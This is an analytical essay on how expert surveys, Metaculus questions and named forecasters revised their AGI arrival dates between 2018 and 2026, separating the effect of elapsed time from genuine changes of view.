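Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Those shares suggest that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. The matched group must include at least 204 experts, so the 95% margin of error on their average change is about 0.12, and their rise of 0.20 is probably real. There are at most 60 superforecasters, so their margin is at least 0.22. Their rise looks real too, but its size and the apparent difference between the two groups are quite uncertain.

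The 264 people are about two-thirds of the original panel. If the missing third had not revised their forecasts, a rise of 0.20 levels would shrink to about 0.13. They would have to have lowered their forecasts by about 0.4 levels on average to cancel the rise, which seems unlikely. The panel may also be drifting away from the experts it is supposed to represent, which is a harder problem. Its members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write out their reasons, and few of their colleagues think about AI forecasts that often.

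The share of experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" also grew, from 38% to 53%. This is weaker evidence than the change in the mean, because forecasts tend to become more concentrated as the target year approaches, which can put more experts in the most popular category even without a general shift toward higher levels.

AI progress between surveys gave the panelists reasons to revise. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel had expected. A commenter there pointed out that the jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because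 33% meant five problems out of 15 and four earlier models had solved three between them.

#### A near miss in the next survey

LEAP's next wave asked about catastrophes and regulation. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's highlights from that wave, does not compare answers with earlier ones, but several questions would be worth repeating. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released.

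The event did not happen in June 2026, so the forecast should move slightly later under the elapsed-time calculation. But most forecasters would probably move it earlier because they had seen how ready the government was to act, which would be a genuine revision.

### What LEAP's next AGI date should be

The spring 2026 survey also included a question about AGI for the first time, so the baseline can be calculated before the second set of answers exists. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It counts AGI as having arrived when a majority of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists.

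The experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, their median date was 2050, and their 25% and 75% dates were 2039 and 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 points puts the experts' median at about 2057 when the chance of no AGI this century is included.

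The survey didn't ask about the first year, so its probability has to be estimated. If the 20% before 2039 is spread evenly, each year gets about 1.6%. That is a reasonable upper limit, since most forecasters would think 2027 less likely than 2038. The largest elapsed-time shifts are then:

| Answer | Spring 2026 | After one year without agreement | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance before 2100 | 80% | 79.7% | 79.3% |
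| 25% date, if before 2100 | 2039 | 2039.7 | 2040.3 |
| 50% date, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2050.6 | 2051.2 |
| 75% date, if before 2100 | 2065 | 2065.7 | 2066.4 |
| 50% date overall | 2057.5 | 2058.1 | 2058.7 |

If the hazard starts near zero and rises, the dates move by only a few weeks in the first year. So if the experts answer again in spring 2027 and haven't changed their minds, their conditional median should be 2050 or 2051. An answer of 2045 would be a revision of between five and six years toward earlier arrival, and 2055 would be a revision of more than four years toward later arrival.

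These figures are approximate because they treat the group's medians as one person's forecast. Suppose three panelists give AGI chances of 80%, 100% and 50% of coming before 2100, and, if it does, chances of 20%, 50% and 90% of coming by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' overall chances by 2050 are 16%, 50% and 45%, with a median of 45%. Each panelist's full answers would remove this error. They would also let the institute recalculate the 2026 baseline for the people who answer again, whose starting date may differ from the full panel's, as it did among the 2016 respondents.

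The panelists may not agree that AGI exists until well after it arrives. Using their agreement as the test has the advantage that LEAP can check it by polling them. But the panel can move much closer to a majority in a year without reaching one. If the share who think AGI exists grows from 5% to 40%, everyone should expect a majority much sooner.

Some panelists may also answer a simpler question than the one they were asked. Murphy and colleagues had earlier asked what share of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. They first reported the answers as the experts' own probabilities for each outcome, then later corrected the wording. A panelist who makes the same mistake with the AGI question will give a date for AGI instead of a date for agreement. If more panelists read the question correctly the second time, the median date could move later without anyone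 changing their mind.

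## The Metaculus forecasts of AGI since 2020

Unlike the panels, Metaculus has a forecast for every day since 2020, so a reader can date a change of view to the week. However, the forecasters keep changing, and the site gives the most weight to the most recent forecasts.

### What the two questions ask

The weaker question opened in January 2020. Its original text, *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), asks when someone will first announce a single system that can do four things:

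- pass a Turing test of the standard needed for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award
- score 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

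The system must also be able to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example, so a developer can't just combine four specialized programs.

The general question opened in August 2020 and is much harder. Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* gives the criteria as they stood in June 2022. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine, and assemble a model Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* no longer includes the 75% minimum. Dropping the minimum made the target slightly easier, so it can't explain any move to a later date.

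The HLMI question assumes that science continues without disruption, but neither Metaculus question does, so a growing fear of war can also push the Metaculus dates later. A Chinese war over Taiwan had by far the most votes among the leading considerations that Longterm Wiki copied from the general question's page.

The rules for settling the weak question also complicate the correction for elapsed time. The answer is the day a qualifying system was first publicly described, even if it is only later judged to qualify. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts vote. A system announced last year could still turn out to qualify, so a forecaster can sensibly leave some probability on past dates. The conditioning formula removes all of that probability, which makes the calculated shift too large.

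### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Each forecaster builds a distribution by mixing up to five bell-shaped logistic curves. Metaculus then combines these distributions, giving recent ones more weight so that the result responds to big changes of opinion without following every outlier. The site numbers the current forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast k a weight proportional to e^√k.

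These weights heavily favor recent forecasts. With 354 forecasters, the number on the weak question in mid-April 2022, the newest 19 forecasts carry about 41% of the weight and the newest 60 about 83%. With 1,900 forecasters, roughly the number on the general question in late 2026, the newest 190 carry about 90%. The community forecast therefore mostly reflects the views of the last couple of hundred people to enter a forecast.

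Metaculus doesn't adjust an abandoned forecast for the time that has passed without AGI. The old date keeps counting toward the aggregate until the forecaster updates it or newer entries outweigh it. Metaculus also lets forecasters who haven't changed their minds "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same values again. For a question about a date, reaffirming amounts to a revision toward earlier arrival, and the site counts the entry as new.

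A single logistic curve has a hazard that always rises if the time axis is evenly spaced. For forecasters who use one, elapsed time can move the forecast date later by at most the time that has passed. With a mixture of several curves, it can move the date later by more than that.

### The record

Most of the recent readings come from Metaculus' question page, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The best record for earlier years is posts and articles from the time. A blogger repeatedly checked the weak AGI question during 2022 and recorded the dates in *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022) and *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022). Chris Leong posted *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), and commenters on the first post added older figures. Scott Alexander covered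 the 2022 drop in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). The Decoder's news article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, from about mid-2023, compared the weak AGI and AGI forecasts with their earlier levels.

**Weakly general AI**

| Reading | Median date | 25% and 75% dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | The Decoder |
| August and November 2020 | 2032 | | comments on Leong 2022 |
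| October 2021 | 2047 | | comments on Leong 2022 |
| Early April 2022 | 2042 | | Leong 2022 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | | Leong 2022 |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | Alexander |
| 21 April 2022 | Jan 2032 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 19 June 2022 | Jan 2029 | | *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* |
| 9 December 2022 | Oct 2027 | | *The end of the world is getting nearer* |
| Mid-2023 | Jan 2026 | | The Decoder |
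| 21 December 2024 | Dec 2026 | Sep 2025, Oct 2029 | Metaculus |
| 2 March 2025 | Oct 2026 | Sep 2025, May 2029 | Metaculus |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | Dec 2025, May 2030 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | Apr 2027 | Jan 2026, Jun 2030 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2025 | Sep 2027 | Apr 2026, May 2031 | Metaculus |
| Second half of 2026 | Sep 2027 | Sep 2026, Nov 2029 | Metaculus |

**General AI**

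| Reading | Median date | 25% and 75% dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | mid-2057 | | The Decoder |
| June 2022 | Apr 2038 | | Transpolitica |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | | Leong 2023 |
| Mid-2023 | Oct 2031 | | The Decoder |
| 22 February 2025 | Apr 2030 | Oct 2026, Apr 2038 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | Jul 2032 | Nov 2027, Dec 2041 | Metaculus |
| 26 February 2026 | Apr 2033 | | Longterm Wiki |
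| Second half of 2026 | Nov 2030 | Mar 2028, Oct 2036 | Metaculus |

The Decoder dates the 2057 figure only to "a year ago". The forecast on the general question had moved to a much earlier date by June 2022, so the figure probably comes from before the April drop.

The next table splits each change in the forecast date, in years, into the effect of elapsed time and genuine revision. The split assumes that no forecaster's hazard rate falls over time, so elapsed time alone moves the date later by between zero and the full time between readings.

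| Question and period | Published change | Time between readings | Genuine revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, Nov 2020 to early Apr 2022 | 10 later | 1.4 | 8.6 to 10 later |
| Weak, early Apr to Jun 2022 | 13 earlier | 0.2 | about 13 earlier |
| Weak, Jun 2022 to mid-2023 | 3 earlier | 1 | 3 to 4 earlier |
| Weak, mid-2023 to Dec 2024 | 0.9 later | 1.5 | 0.9 later to 0.6 earlier |
| Weak, Dec 2024 to Oct 2025 | 0.8 later | 0.8 | 0.8 later to none |
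| Weak, Oct 2025 to late 2026 | 0.1 earlier | 0.8 to 1 | 0.1 to 1.1 earlier |
| General, early 2022 to Jun 2022 | 19 earlier | a few months | about 19 earlier |
| General, Jun 2022 to mid-2023 | 6.5 earlier | 1 | 6.5 to 7.5 earlier |
| General, mid-2023 to Feb 2025 | 1.5 earlier | 1.7 | 1.5 to 3.2 earlier |
| General, Feb 2025 to Feb 2026 | 3 later | 1 | 2 to 3 later |
| General, Feb to late 2026 | 2.4 earlier | 0.4 to 0.7 | 2.4 to 3.1 earlier |

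### The drift of 2021

Elapsed time explains little of the rise in the median from 2032 to 2042. Even if the median had moved two years later for every year that passed, 17 months would account for less than three of the ten years. A shift that fast would require the hazard rate to fall by half by the median date.

It is harder to say what the forecasters had learned. A commenter on Leong's 2022 post wondered whether they were reacting to the lack of any GPT-4 announcement. That would be a genuine revision, because the absence of an expected sign is evidence. The forecast date for the general question also drifted later during 2021. The writer Gwern, commenting on Leong's 2023 post, found this odd because research in 2021 had kept supporting the idea that bigger models work better.

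The low starting point may be part of the answer. The weak median had fallen from 2050 to 2032 within months in 2020, and the 2050 figure came from only about 20 people. With so few forecasters and such steep weights, a handful of entries could have produced much of both the fall and the later rise.

### The fall of 2022

In April 2022 the weak median dropped from 2042 to 2033 in about two weeks. Alexander called it the sharpest correction in the question's history, but pointed out that the forecast had been at 2033 before, in 2020. Correcting for elapsed time strengthens that observation. A forecaster who said 2032 in November 2020 and learned nothing for 17 months except that no qualifying system had appeared could have arrived at 2033 by waiting. The April drop therefore returned the median to roughly where the 2020 forecast would have been by then. Only the further drop, to January 2029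 by June, went beyond that.

#### New results

Several impressive systems appeared that spring. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper argued that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computing power. Google announced PaLM, a very large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions. Alexander doubted that these justified halving the forecast time remaining, from 20 years to ten, because the past decade had brought four or five equally exciting advances.

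The objection is weaker when the drop is measured in probability. When the median had fallen to 2039, the community's 30% date was about 2030, so each year in between accounted for only about two percentage points. To move the median from 2039 to 2033, forecasters had to raise the probability of AGI by 2033 from about 37% to 50%. That increase of about 13 points is large for one week, but slightly smaller than the 15-point shift among AI researchers between their 2022 and 2023 surveys.

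#### New forecasters

A commenter on Leong's post said that about 60 people had joined the question in the few days before 12 April. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, counted a rise from 284 forecasters to 354 in a month, and asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined.

The recency weights make this a serious worry. If the 60 newcomers had been the last to enter, they would have held five-sixths of the weight, and the published median would have been close to their own even if nobody else had changed their forecast. Far fewer newcomers can be enough to shift the median. In one week that spring, when the question had 298 forecasters, the median moved from 2043 to 2039 while just under 18 new entries came in.

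But some of the older forecasters returned as well, which reduces the newcomers' share. Only the individual forecasts could settle the matter.

#### Following the crowd

Metaculus hides the community forecast when a question first opens, so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones. Once it is visible, some people follow it. Alexander worried about an information cascade. Many of the site's AI forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky had just announced that he was extremely pessimistic about humanity surviving AI. His post frightened people, though it contained little new about timelines.

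Deference to the crowd probably can't produce a large fall in the median by itself. If all forecasters split the difference between their own view and the crowd's, the crowd still settles at the average of their own views, only more slowly. Deference matters more when combined with turnover, because existing forecasters who follow a median that newcomers have moved earlier will appear to have revised independently. Even a matched sample would therefore not cleanly separate turnover from genuine revision.

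#### Whether anyone would build it

The weak question requires an unusual combination of skills. One forecaster said their main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system, since AI might be able to do each for years before a developer combined them. In May, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat and play Atari games. The forecaster, who had already predicted 2034 when the community predicted 2042, then moved to 2026.

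That is a genuine revision of eight years, but much of it concerns what researchers choose to work on, so it is weak evidence of how soon AI will match people. It also can't explain most of the fall in the community median, which had already reached January 2032 by 21 April, weeks before Gato. At most the last three years of the fall came after Gato.

The general question includes no Atari game, and its median fell by about 19 years at around the same time. A doubt specific to the weak question would not have changed that forecast. New results best explain why both medians fell, and the newcomers and the weighting probably explain why the weak one fell so fast. Panic seems a poor explanation for the whole drop, since the weak median never returned to the 2030s.

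The general forecast was less steady. It moved from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, a delay of seven years in roughly two months. Very little happened in AI that summer to justify the change. A single reading of this question can easily differ by several years from the same crowd's forecast a few weeks later.

#### ChatGPT came late

On 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the blogger checked again and found that the weak median was October 2027, down from March 2029 in early July. *The end of the world is getting nearer* concludes that if ChatGPT had moved the forecast, it was "not by much". Most of the fall on both questions came before ChatGPT's release. The AI researchers did not shorten their forecast by 13 years until their 2023 survey. The Metaculus forecasters had already reacted to research papers, so they had less to revise when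 the chatbots arrived.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Between December 2024 and October 2025, the weak question's median moved from December 2026 to September 2027. This delay of nine and a half months over ten months is about what forecasters who assumed a constant hazard rate would report without changing their minds.

Conditioning the community curve on no arrival in those ten months gives an even larger shift. The curve had put about 28% on that period, and removing it moves the median to April 2028, half a year later than the median the community published. By that baseline, forecasters revised slightly toward earlier arrival even though their median date moved later. But conditioning an average overstates the shift, and some of the 28% may have come from people who thought a qualifying system already existed, so the direction of the revision is unknown.

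The 25% date shows the effect of elapsed time more clearly. In March 2025 it was 1 September, about six months ahead, and in late October it was 9 April 2026, a little over five months ahead. For most of 2025, forecasters as a group gave a one-in-four chance that the event would happen within about half a year or had already happened.

On the general question, some of the shift toward later dates was genuine revision. In the February 2025 curve, the hazard (the annual chance of AGI arriving if it has not already) was about 18% at the start and 9% beyond the median, so the median should move about two years later for each year that passes without AGI. Conditioning the curve on one such year gives a median of spring 2032. The actual median in February 2026 was April 2033, so forecasters revised it about one year later. If elapsed time alone moved each forecaster's date back by no more than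 the time that had passed, the revision was two to three years.

80,000 Hours reports a smaller rise for the same period, with both the 25% and the 50% dates two years later than they were a year earlier. Elapsed time could explain all of that increase. The starting month matters because the forecast fluctuates so much.

Then the general median fell from April 2033 to November 2030 during 2026, which can only be a revision. Todd (2026) offers a plausible reason in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Most of the forecasts Todd checked had predicted slower progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. For example, most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person three hours, and it did so in April. Todd adds that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024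 would last. If Metaculus forecasters had expected a slowdown, they would have moved to later dates in 2025 and to earlier ones once the slowdown failed to come. Nobody has tested this on the individual forecasts.

Between the start and end of this period, about a year and a half, the general question's median moved seven months later, from April 2030 to November 2030. With constant individual hazards, an unchanged crowd's median would have moved to late 2031, so the real revision was about a year toward earlier arrival, even though the later date makes forecasters look slightly more cautious. The weak question's median hardly moved between October 2025 and late 2026, which probably also reflects a revision toward earlier arrival.

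Metaculus reports these dates more precisely than they warrant. In March 2023 the medians for weak and general AGI were about eight years apart, yet a related question put superintelligence only 42.6 months after weak AGI, as a commenter on Leong's 2023 post noticed. A superintelligent system ought to meet the general question's criteria, so superintelligence should not arrive before general AGI. The mismatch was smaller but still present in late 2026, when the medians were 38 months apart and Metaculus put superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI. Different people answer each question, and medians don't subtract exactly, but that hardly explains a mismatch as large as the one in 2023.

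### Drawing a line through the revisions

In March 2023 another commenter on Leong's post fitted a straight line to the history of the general question. The median had been falling by 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the median would match the current date on 9 October 2025, meaning that forecasters would then expect AGI immediately.

On that day, the median was in late 2032 or early 2033, about seven years away. The line matched the forecast's direction at first, as the median kept falling by roughly three years in the two years after March 2023, but the median then began to move later.

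The line fitted badly even when it was new. It passes through late 2039 in March 2023, when the actual median was about 2033, because a straight line can't follow a forecast that rose through 2021 and then fell sharply. At Gwern's suggestion, the commenter refitted it to the data from 2022 onward, which changed the slope to 16 years per year and the meeting point to October 31, 2023. Both starting dates were reasonable, but they gave meeting points two years apart, and both were wrong. Another commenter in the thread saw a single steep step in early 2022 followed by a nearly flat stretch, which implies no meeting point.

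A more basic problem with the method is that a past fall in the median is a reason to expect a further one only if the crowd is slow to react. A forecaster who believed the line would enter 2025 immediately instead of waiting until that year, and the trend would end. Extending the line also assumes that forecasters move their dates a year earlier as easily when they expect AGI soon as when they expect it decades away. The general median was 35 years away in early 2022, 16 in June of that year and eight in mid-2023. Forecasters can halve the remaining time repeatedly without reaching zero, and to bring the median to the present day they would have to think there was a 50% chance that AGI already exists.

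That autumn, an article in the magazine Return (2022) made a similar extrapolation by what it called "looking at Metaculus trends and squinting". It projected that the forecast date for what seems to be the weak question, then 2028, would fall to 2025 by the time that year arrived. In October 2025, the median was still almost two years away.

Predicting that a forecast will move is much easier than predicting which way. In 2022 one Metaculus user gave an 80% chance that, at some point in the next three years, the general median would get five years shorter, and an 85% chance that it would get five years longer. Both happened within months.

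### Asking forecasters what they will forecast

In *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), Metaculus also asked people directly to predict the arrival date for AGI that leading forecasters would give two years later. The question opened on 15 July 2020 and closed on 26 April 2022. It must refer to the weak question, because the general question didn't exist until five weeks after this one opened. The 81 participants ended with a median of May 2035 and quartiles of May 2031 and October 2040, but the answer was June 2030.

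Asking people to predict the crowd's later forecast measures how much they expect it to be revised, which can't otherwise be observed. The expected revision is the date they expect the crowd to give later, minus the date it gives now, minus the shift due to elapsed time over the interval. For consistent forecasters it should be near zero, though not exactly zero when the forecast is a median.

When the question closed, nine weeks before July, the weak median was at about January 2032. Elapsed time could add a few months at most, so the participants were predicting that the crowd's median would move to a date about three years later, but it moved to an earlier one.

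The phrase "top forecasters" may account for part of the three years. On 3 July 2022 the community median was March 2029, 15 months before the official answer, so Metaculus presumably used a different aggregate for that answer. At the time it also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to people with good records. If that figure was also 15 months later than the community median in April, it was about spring 2033, and the participants expected a delay of two years.

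The 2035 figure more likely reflects neglect than a belief that April's fall was an overreaction, though that belief was reasonable and the general question did move later again for a while in September. The weak median fell from 2042 at the start of April to 2032 near the end, and a quiet question would show about 2035 if only some of its participants had returned to update. Giving recent forecasts more weight can't correct for this when there are few of them.

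The result fell only 11 months outside the middle half of the distribution. A better version of the question would name the aggregate, stay open until the week before it resolves, and ask for the future probability of arrival by a fixed year. Forecasters' expectations of that probability should exactly match the conditioned old forecast, so any gap would show that they expected a revision they had not yet made.

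## Named forecasters who published their revisions and reasons

Only a few people have repeatedly published AGI dates under their own names. Their records avoid the turnover in forecasters that complicates the surveys and the Metaculus series. But some of the older dates are reconstructed from memory, and the event being forecast has often changed.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, have the two fullest records of forecasts. The AI Futures Project published both records in January 2026. Kokotajlo's forecasts go back to 2018 and Lifland's to 2021.

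### Kokotajlo's flat line

The project inferred each of Kokotajlo's first two medians, 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, from a single probability. Kokotajlo had given human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and later 40%. Comparing those two probabilities directly is safer and gives a revision of at least ten percentage points toward earlier arrival.

The next forecast, 2030, dates from November 2020 and is for a "point of no return", after which people can no longer change how things turn out. That point need not coincide with AGI, so the apparent fall of 20 years within one year may come partly from the change in what was being forecast.

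By December 2022 the median was 2027, and in January 2025 it was still 2027. On a graph this is a flat line. With a constant hazard, though, waiting alone would have moved it to mid-2029. By repeating 2027, Kokotajlo revised about two years toward earlier arrival. (The start of the flat stretch is uncertain. The project links the drop to 2027 with Kokotajlo joining OpenAI in late 2022, but quotes Kokotajlo as having joined in early 2022.)

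A closer calculation is possible for the later part of the record because Kokotajlo posted a full distribution in an online comment in February 2024. It gave 15% to each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, 10% to 2027, 5% to each of 2028 and 2029, 3% to 2030, and 2% to each year from 2031 to 2035, with the rest in a long tail. The median falls in mid-2027. The table compares this forecast, conditioned on non-arrival, with Kokotajlo's later statements.

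| When | Stated median | February 2024 forecast, conditioned | Genuine revision since February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | mid-2028 | 1 year earlier |
| February 2025 | 2028 | September 2028 | almost none |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | June 2029 | half a year later |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | end of 2029 | about 1 year later |

Between February 2024 and January 2026 the median moved about three and a half years later. Waiting explains two and a half of those years, which is more than the 23 months that passed. The hazard peaks at 21% in 2026 and falls to 11% in 2028, so the usual rule that waiting delays the median by no more than the time elapsed doesn't hold.

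Starting the comparison in January 2025 gives a larger revision. The median moved three and a half years later over the next year. Elapsed time accounts for at most one of those years if the hazard was rising, or one and a half at the rate the 2024 curve implies. The revision toward later arrival was therefore at least two years, not one. The two comparisons differ because the January 2025 forecast of 2027 was a year earlier than the 2024 forecast implied.

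In February 2025 Kokotajlo attributed his move from 2027 to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about the gap between benchmark scores and real work. But a year of elapsed time alone would have produced the same date. He may have grown more confident of early arrival during 2024 before the argument reversed that, or he may have kept giving 2027 for a year without updating it.

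All of this depends on figures Kokotajlo gave "off the top of my head". If he had assigned 8% instead of 5% to each of 2028 and 2029, the baseline for January 2026 would be early 2029 and the revision would be 1.7 years.

### Lifland's longer journey

Lifland never published a year-by-year distribution for the whole period, so the ranges below use only the limits of zero and the time elapsed. The upper limit assumes that Lifland's hazard was not falling.

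| When | Median for AGI | Genuine revision | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | | similar to another forecaster's estimate |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 10 to 11 years earlier | surprising scores on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 12 to 13.5 earlier | forgotten, probably GPT-4 and others' views |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 3 to 3.5 earlier | forgotten, partly the company Lifland kept |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 3 to 3.5 earlier | early results from a new model, and a benchmark |
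| April 2025 | 2031 | 1 to 1.3 earlier | two versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 1.7 to 2 later | mainly corrections to the model |
| November 2025 | 2035 | 1.7 to 2 later | early results from its replacement |

Elapsed time explains very little of the large early changes. It explains more in 2025, but still less than a year of the four-year delay.

The published reasons are incomplete. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his median moved from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035. Those two revisions account for 15 of the 29 years by which it moved earlier between 2021 and April 2025.

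### How 2027 became 2034 in the news

In October 2026, Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034 that January. Kokotajlo's actual median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 in January 2026, a change of about two and a half years. At the rate implied by the 2024 curve, elapsed time accounts for about 1.1 of those years. That leaves roughly 1.3 years of genuine revision, compared with the seven-year shift Voss reported.

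The first mistake was to treat 2027 as the median. Lifland said in episode *50* of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2026) that the timing of the *AI 2027* scenario was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028, as the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledged. In November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

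The number 2034 doesn't appear in Kokotajlo's record. It may come from an error the AI Futures Project found in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. The website for the project's new model showed results from Lifland's settings by default, and the newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The project has since changed the default.

As years pass without the forecast event, a forecaster's median usually moves later even if they revise nothing, but their most likely year stays the same until it has passed. This is because ruling out the elapsed years multiplies the probability of every remaining year by the same factor. A forecaster who repeats the same median has therefore usually revised their forecast, while one who publishes only a most likely year and repeats it may not have.

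Scenario writing adds a further bias. A commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* pointed out that repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next gives a date earlier than the most likely date overall. Suppose progress has four stages, each with a constant hazard and an average length of one year. The most likely length of each stage is zero, so a scenario built from those lengths would finish immediately. The most likely total is three years, and the median is nearly 3.7 years.

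### New evidence, rethinking and a different question

A forecaster's stated reasons can help separate the causes of any change that elapsed time doesn't explain. The forecaster may have seen new evidence, reconsidered old evidence, or started forecasting a different event. Only revisions based on new evidence are much help in judging whether AI progress has been faster or slower than expected.

The two men say they moved to later dates at the end of 2025 mostly because they had changed their reasoning. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because it treats AI's contribution to AI research differently. The project says that this improvement changed its views more than the new evidence did, so the later dates were not a sign that AI was stalling. Kokotajlo's intuition still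 favored earlier dates, but he mostly deferred to the model.

Ryan Greenblatt's update of August 2025 was closer to a response to evidence. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt gives these chances that AI will fully automate AI research and development:

| | Start of 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| By the start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

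Even if the original 25% was spread evenly over four years, the eight months that passed accounted for only about four of those points. Removing them lowers the first figure to 22% and the second to 48%, so at least seven of the ten points lost before 2029 were genuine revision. Nearly all of the change is in the years before 2029. If automation has not arrived by then, its chance of arriving in the next four years was 33% on the old figures and 35% on the new ones.

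Greenblatt moved his forecast later even though AI progress had sped up, because he had thought a much bigger jump was plausible and it hadn't happened. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In 2025 that length was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically. Greenblatt had thought AI might manage eight-hour tasks by then.

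Forecasters sometimes revise when nothing new has happened. In comments on the forum copy of an April update, *q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), Greenblatt first described a position between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then withdrew it after "thinking more carefully" and moved to a slightly later forecast. Greenblatt added that these views were not very stable on reflection.

Ajeya Cotra's successive forecasts reflect changes in the definition of the event as well as changes of view. Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated the computing power needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain, had a median of 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the date to about 2040. All ten years of that change are revision, but part of it came from picturing a lower bar for what counts as transformative. In the November 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Cotra answered a different question: when AI could do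 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Cotra's median was 13 years away, or 2036, compared with four years for Kokotajlo and 40 for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. The medians of 2050, 2040 and 2036 therefore refer to three different events and don't form a single trend.

### Three updates in 2026

During 2026 the AI Futures Project reversed the direction of its forecast revisions. Its updates focus on the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

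| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

#### April

The shortening of about a year and a half was entirely genuine revision. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast growth in METR's task lengths. METR's revised measurements also showed a faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

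Kokotajlo also lowered the length of the tasks that an Automated Coder must complete 80% of the time from three years to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at Kokotajlo's new pace. On a simple exponential trend, about a third of the shortening of the timeline therefore came from a judgment about how much ability is enough, which Kokotajlo made in response to Opus 4.6 but which no measurement determined.

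#### August

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter, but Kokotajlo's shortened more than that suggests. His median moved about half a year earlier over four months, so the time left until the median date fell from a little over two years to 15 months.

The update added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus 1 would double every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

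A forecast built this way can be checked long before the event. Uplift should reach 3 by January 2027. If it is still 2 then and the other two numbers haven't changed, the forecast date moves five months later, regardless of the probability the forecaster had given to arrival in the meantime.

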